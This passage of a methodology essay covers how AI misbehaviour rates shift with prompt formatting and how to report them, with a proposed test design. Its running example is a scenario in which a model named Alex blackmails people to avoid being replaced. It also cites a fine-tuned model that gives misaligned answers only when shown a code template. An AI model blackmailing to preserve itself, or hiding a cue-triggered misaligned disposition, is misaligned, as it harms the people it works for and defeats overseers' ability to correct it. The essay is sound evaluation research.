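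Plain-text prompts also test a post-trained model outside the format people normally use. When Maczan removed the chat template, the models' average internal states moved most of the way back toward those of the base models. A plain-text comparison may therefore miss much of what post-training does in practice. Running the post-trained model in its chat template as well shows how much the plain-text comparison misses.

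A base model cannot always handle the chat template. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given one. Plain text can fail too, and in the study of games, four of the 14 additional wordings did not yield enough usable data, in some cases because base models put too little probability on the permitted answers. Dropping such formats is sensible, but the comparison then covers only formats that the base model can handle.

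Two models given identical text may also respond to it for different reasons. A base model may treat a question-and-answer layout as a page from a quiz. Murray and colleagues found that a post-trained model can reject true facts when a question has a particular format, because of accidental patterns in its post-training data. A paired test would detect the resulting difference, but it would not show whether post-training had changed the model's values or taught it an accidental response to the layout.

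### What instability says about role-play

Some researchers think of language models as playing characters, with no stable identity of their own. If a blackmail rate moves between 2% and 43% when only the spacing changes, one possible explanation is that the model was playing a villain in some layouts.

The swing is evidence against a stable disposition to blackmail, which should produce similar rates however the emails are laid out. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that if a model's character is more than superficial role-play, it must consist of values that stay stable across situations and over time. A tendency to blackmail that changes with the spacing of the emails does not meet that condition.

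But failing the test does not show that the model is playing a character. Role-play explains why a screenplay might produce more blackmail than an email archive, because the two suggest different people. An extra space suggests no one in particular, and it could change the rate by altering how the text is tokenized, without changing the kind of speaker the model predicts.

Answers can also be unstable because a model gives them without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and an unrelated statement. A coherent model should choose the more desirable versions at least as often as the less desirable ones. GPT-5.4 did so across all seven versions in 41.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with it. For the smallest GPT-5.4 model, the figures were 25.3% and 58.2%. The test is strict,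 since one small reversal counts as a failure, but the gains suggest that some of the incoherence came from answering without reasoning, as base models usually do.

A rate can depend on format because the model has learned to behave differently in that format. In the experiment with a Python template, Dubiński and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 after training it on 20% flawed code. Averaged over three training runs, it gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time with the template and at most 2.1% without it. The model seems to have a stable disposition to give misaligned answers that appears only with a cue such as the template.

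Role-play and disposition can also both contribute to the same behavior. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, had six models play characters in 40 stories and compared each decision with what the model did without the character. In about three-quarters of cases, the model's default was already something the character might do. When the two differed, the model was usually more cautious than the character. *EigenBench* (2025) gave five models five different personas and scored their values. The persona explained 79% of the variance and the model explained 21%. Those shares would change with different personas, but they show that a model's own tendencies can still affect its behavior when it follows a role.

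A steady rate doesn't prove a disposition either. A model that always picks the first option will show a steady 50% rate if the researcher balances the option order. A model that treats every layout as the same thriller might blackmail in 40% of runs each time, and eight very similar formats might all produce the same accidental result. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, notes that the same output can come from different internal organizations. Zare argues that evidence of a disposition should include stability under changed incentives and unfamiliar conditions, neither of which is tested by running one scenario in eight layouts.

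For base models, Tice and colleagues offer a more useful concept, the "alignment prior", which is the distribution of aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model draws from when it acts as a particular persona. On that definition, a misbehavior rate describes a model together with a persona. An experimenter could keep the eight formats the same and vary whether the document describes Alex as an AI system, a human employee or the villain of a novel. If the rate changes with the persona in the same direction in all eight formats, the role matters. If the rate changes with the spacing but not with the persona, role-play is a poor explanation for the differences between formats.

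## Whether to report misbehavior across many equivalent formats

If a model's blackmail rate is 2% with one prompt layout and 43% with another, a researcher can test many layouts and publish a summary of the results. Several research groups have proposed this for accuracy tests, but they recommend different summaries. Their proposals also need some changes to work for misbehavior tests, where a high score is bad and a test may consist of a single scenario.

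### Which summary to publish

Sclar and colleagues, who built FormatSpread to find the best and worst formats, recommend reporting the range between the two. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that the choice of summary should depend on its purpose. They recommend the maximum for a developer who will build one prompt into a product, because the developer can pick the prompt that works best. For a company presenting a new model, they recommend the average. The two can differ enormously. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place among 16 models with a maximum of 74%, but they averaged only 17% and 15% over all versions of the instructions. Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score for platforms with many uses, which lowers the maximum when the average is far below it:

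$$\text{combined} = \text{max} \times \bigl(1 - (\text{max} - \text{average})\bigr).$$

Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate the whole distribution of scores across formats and report its quantiles. They suggest the 5% quantile, which about 19 in 20 formats beat, as a guide to what an inexperienced user would get. The median describes a typical format, and the 95% quantile describes what an expert prompt writer could achieve. When the score is a misbehavior rate, the high quantiles are the worrying ones because higher scores mean more misbehavior.

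Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, argue for reporting the worst case. They wrote ten paraphrases of each user request in a set and had a judge compare models' responses with GPT-4's. Llama-2-70B-chat's win rate was 54.9% counting only the best wording of each request, and 9.4% counting only the worst. The worst wording varied from request to request, so no single style of prompt produced the 9.4%.

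These are the summaries for the eight invented formats from the previous section:

| Summary | Value | Best use for misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 2% to 43% | Showing how much layout matters |
| Average | 20% | Comparing models |
| Median | 16% | Describing a typical format |
| Highest rate | 43% | Judging risk |
| Combined score | 33% | None, since 33% is neither a rate in any format nor an average |

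The average rate suits comparisons because it uses every response and becomes more precise as the number of formats grows, while the highest rate depends heavily on how many formats the researcher tried. But a company that deploys an agent may use one format for thousands of runs. If that format has a 43% rate, the 20% average understates the company's risk, so judging risk requires looking at the upper end of the distribution.

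All of these summaries can hide differences between scenarios. In October 2026, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, proposed estimating, for each question $q$, the probability $A_q$ that a model succeeds on a random wording of it. From these probabilities they calculate the chance of at least one success in $k$ random wordings, and the chance that all $k$ succeed:

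$$\text{Access@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[1 - (1 - A_q)^k\bigr], \qquad \text{Reliable@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[A_q^k\bigr].$$

In a misbehavior test, "success" would mean that the model misbehaves. Suppose two models both average 20% over ten scenarios. Model A misbehaves in a fifth of the formats in every scenario, while model B misbehaves in every format of two scenarios and never in the other eight. If each scenario appears in five random formats, model A misbehaves at least once in 67% of the scenarios and model B in 20%. Such differences are common in accuracy tests. Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models with averages within 2 points of each other, and Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the models in opposite orders for about half of those pairs.

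With only one scenario, this profile is a single number, the average over formats, so it is useful only when a test has a fair number of scenarios.

### How PromptEval fills in missing results

Testing 80 formats on 50 scenarios means 4,000 combinations. Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, runs a small share of them and estimates the rest, on the assumption that a format which raises the score on some questions will tend to raise it on others. Applied to misbehavior, it would work like this:

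1. Choose combinations at random, but keep the number of tests about equal for every format and for every scenario.
2. Give each format $i$ a number $\theta_i$ for how strongly it encourages misbehavior, and each scenario $j$ a number $\beta_j$ for how strongly it discourages it. Fit these numbers to the results, assuming that the probability of misbehavior is
$$\sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$
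3. Estimate each format's rate over all $J$ scenarios, using the observed result $Y_{ij}$ (1 for misbehavior, 0 otherwise) where there is one and the predicted probability elsewhere:
$$\hat{S}_i = \frac{1}{J}\Bigl(\sum_{j\ \text{tested}} Y_{ij} + \sum_{j\ \text{untested}} \sigma(\hat\theta_i - \hat\beta_j)\Bigr).$$
4. Sort the formats by estimated rate and read off the quantiles.

Suppose a scenario has a 5% misbehavior rate in a typical format, and results on other scenarios put another format one unit of log-odds above typical. PromptEval would predict a rate of 12.5% for the scenario in that format without testing that combination. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. More elaborate versions of the method also share information between formats with common features, such as colons or line breaks.

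On MMLU, Polo and colleagues could accurately estimate the quantiles over 100 formats with about as much testing as two ordinary runs with one format. Estimating the median usually took only 200 tests per subject. Extreme quantiles, which matter for assessing risk, took more.

With a single scenario, the method has no others to borrow from. It also assumes that a format pushes every scenario in the same direction, which is doubtful. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models and attributed 54% of the variation between wordings to particular combinations of wording and example, rather than to some wordings being better overall. Prediction errors may partly cancel in a format's average, but a filled-in value for one scenario in one format shouldn't be reported as a measured rate.

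### What more formats cost

Testing 80 formats costs 80 times as much as testing one if each format gets the same number of responses. But a researcher can keep the total fixed and divide it among more formats. With $F$ formats, $T$ responses in total, a between-format variance $V_b$ and an average within-format variance $V_w$ per response, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_b}{F} + \frac{V_w}{T}} .$$

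In the eight-format example, $V_b$ is 230 squared percentage points and $V_w$ is 1,387. For 800 responses, this gives:

| Formats | Responses per format | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 15.2 points |
| 8 | 100 | 5.5 points |
| 80 | 10 | 2.1 points |
| 800 | 1 | 1.4 points |

Every row uses the same total number of responses. An estimate from only eight responses, one in each of eight formats, would have a standard error of 14.2 points, slightly lower than that of an estimate from 800 responses in one format.

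*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different kind of measurement. If extra prompts are independent and take no effort to obtain, it is best to collect one response per prompt. Layouts take little effort to obtain because a program can generate them, although someone still has to check them.

The best way to reduce error is different for a benchmark with many questions. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score, so adding questions helped most. But once a researcher had used every available question, running the same prompt wording more times no longer reduced the error. A test with one scenario has this limit from the start because it has no other questions to add.

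Repeating a prompt still helps up to a point. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) recommends repeating each item until the within-item variance divided by the number of repeats is much smaller than the variance between items. If each format counts as an item, these two quantities are equal here after about six responses per format. After 60 responses per format, the first is a tenth of the second, and more responses add little to the precision of the average.

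The number of formats needed depends on the precision required. In *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025), the researcher chooses an error margin and a confidence level, defines the set of equivalent prompts, and runs a cheap reference model on many of them. The researcher then finds the smallest random subset whose average and variance usually fall within the margin, and tests every model on a subset of that size. The default is an error of at most 1 point with 90% probability. With a standard deviation of 15.2 points between formats, estimating the average alone that precisely would take about 625 formats, even without sampling noise. A 5-point margin seems more sensible for a blackmail rate and would take about 25 formats.

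The number of prompts needed also varies between models. In Lior and colleagues' tests on MMLU, the standard deviation across prompts ranged from under 1 point to more than 5, depending on the model. They found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe estimate of how many prompts Llama-3.3-70B needed, but a base model and its post-trained version may differ more than those two do.

Estimating the upper tail takes more responses than estimating the average, because the researcher has to estimate each format's rate. If the true rate were 20% in all of 80 formats, and the researcher sampled ten responses in each, the worst format would probably show five or six bad responses by luck alone. A careless report would then give the highest rate as 50% or 60%. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), estimates of a prompt's failure rate settled after roughly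 20 to 50 responses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three responses per prompt, but only to classify the model's usual response to each prompt, which is easier than measuring a rate.

A two-stage test reduces the number of responses needed. The researcher first runs many formats with a few responses each, which gives a good estimate of the average rate. The researcher then collects perhaps 100 new responses for each of the formats with the highest rates and uses only those new responses to calculate the published upper tail. Mizrahi and colleagues similarly advise developers who pick the best of many prompts to check it on new examples.

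### Objections and replies

An average can hide the one format that triggers misbehavior. If a model blackmails 80% of the time in one format and never in the other 79, its average is 1%, the same as for a model that blackmails 1% of the time in every format. Publishing the result for each tested format reveals the difference if the sample includes the format that triggers blackmail. If a share $p$ of all equivalent formats trigger the behavior, a random sample of $F$ formats misses them all with probability $(1-p)^F$. For a 5% share, a sample of eight formats misses them all 66% of the time, and a sample of 80 does so 2% of the time. For a 1% share, even a sample of 80 misses them all 45% of the time.

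A standard list of dangerous formats would not fill this gap. Cao and colleagues found almost no wordings that were the worst for all seven of their models. Even three Llama models shared only 2% of their worst wordings. Neither a model's internal states nor how predictable a prompt was to the model reliably indicated which wording would do worst.

Another objection is that equivalence is a matter of judgment. For ordinary questions, people can agree fairly well. Faghih and colleagues' human annotators agreed with their automatic checks on 97% to 98% of pairs. Mizrahi and colleagues accepted 90% of the machine-written instructions for one benchmark and 84% for another, and removing the rejected ones hardly changed model rankings. Bad paraphrases may matter more when measuring misbehavior, because one that seems to permit blackmail could change the rate a great deal. Changing only the layout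 avoids most of this risk. People who have not seen the results can check the remaining cases, and disputed formats can go into a separate group.

Testing many formats also gives researchers more chances to pick a result they like. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, call this "prompt hacking" and compare it to p-hacking, where scientists try several analyses and report the one that works. They tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and similar tasks, with about 40 prompts for each of 11 datasets. By giving one model its best prompts and the others their worst, they could put any of the six in first place. Even when only one model used its best prompts and the rest kept the defaults, the fifth-place model could rise to third. A developer can do this unintentionally by reporting whichever prompt worked best during development.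 Researchers can prevent this by choosing the formats before running any model and publishing all the results.

If Hua and colleagues are right, better scoring might be an easier fix. It should come first, since averaging over formats cannot correct a judge that makes the same mistake in all of them, but it may not be enough. Faghih and colleagues used scoring designed for each benchmark and compared rewording a question with sampling the same wording again. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. Rewording produced more disagreement than resampling in 11 of 12 model-benchmark combinations. These tests changed words rather than punctuation, so a small pilot test with careful scoring is the best way to find out whether layout matters for a particular model. If the rates barely differ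 across 20 formats, later tests can use fewer.

Developers could instead train the sensitivity away. When a model trains on several wordings of the same example, each wording produces its own gradient, a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters. Sadrieh found that for 57% of parameters, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions. One of the proposed remedies, Prompt-TIES, works on each parameter separately:

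1. Discard the smallest proposed changes from each wording.
2. Add up the remaining changes to see whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes with the same sign as the total.

If four wordings produce changes of +3, +2, −1 and +0.1, and the last is small enough to discard, the method averages +3 and +2 to get +2.5. Ordinary training would average all four to get about +1.0. Sadrieh's two methods of this kind nearly halved the variation between wordings in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

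This is a promising way to build a steadier product, but it doesn't measure the base model, because the training changes the model. A steady rate can also be high. Sadrieh notes that a model that fails under every wording shows no variation, and the same is true of a model that always blackmails.

Selecting prompts for stability creates a similar problem. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that gave accurate answers and kept giving the same answers when reworded. Their method made answers change less often, sometimes with a modest loss of accuracy. This may help a hospital that controls its own prompts, but a researcher who chose formats this way to measure misbehavior would underestimate how much the rate varies.

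### A design for the blackmail scenario

Suppose that a researcher wants to compare a base model with its post-trained version on the blackmail scenario, written as a plain-text email archive. These features can vary without changing the story:

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Mark after "From", "Date" and "Subject" | Colon, dash, equals sign, tab |
| Capitals in field names | First letter only, all capitals, none |
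| Divider between emails | One blank line, two blank lines, dashes, asterisks, hash signs |
| Arrangement of each header | One line, separate lines |
| Date style | 2025-06-12, 12 June 2025 |

Together they give 240 formats. The researcher keeps the following fixed, because changing them could change what the document means:

- the type of document, since a screenplay needs its own test
- the words of the emails and their order in time
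- the description of Alex and the instructions Alex has received
- the point in the final email where the model starts writing

If the prompt includes demonstrations, such as solved cases from other companies, the program also shuffles them for each format.

The test then has six steps:

1. Have a program draw 80 of the 240 formats at random. Publish the list, the program and the scoring rules before running either model.
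2. Have two people check that all 80 documents tell the same story, and replace any that do not with new random draws before the test begins.
3. Collect ten responses per format from each model, using the same 80 formats. Repeat this without the threat to replace Alex, as a control.
4. Copy the responses into one common layout. A judge model grades coherence and blackmail separately, and people check all the responses it flags as blackmail and a random sample of the rest.
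5. For each model, take the eight formats with the highest blackmail rates and collect 100 new responses in each.
6. Run the post-trained model again with the same 80 documents inside its chat template, and report that result separately.

Steps 3, 5 and 6 need 5,600 responses in total. Formats that produce many incoherent responses stay in the results, because dropping them after the fact would be another way to choose the answer. The researcher would then publish:

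| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The program, the random seed and all 80 formats | Repeat the test and check that nobody selected formats afterward |
| Counts of all, coherent and blackmail responses for every format | Calculate any other summary |
| Average rate over formats, for all responses and for coherent ones, with intervals that treat formats as a sample | Compare models |
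| Standard deviation between formats, after subtracting sampling noise | See how much layout matters |
| Rates from the new responses in the eight worst formats | Judge risk |
| Average difference between the two models within each plain-text format | See what post-training changed |
| Rates without the threat | Check that the threat causes the blackmail |
| The judge's instructions and its agreement with people | Assess the scoring |

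The worst format among the other 160 could still have a higher rate than any in the sample.

A researcher who can collect only 100 responses can improve on the usual method by drawing a new random format for each one. The standard 95% interval then accounts for variation between formats as well as sampling noise, because each response comes from a separate random draw. But with only one response per format, the researcher cannot tell which formats are dangerous or how much their rates differ.
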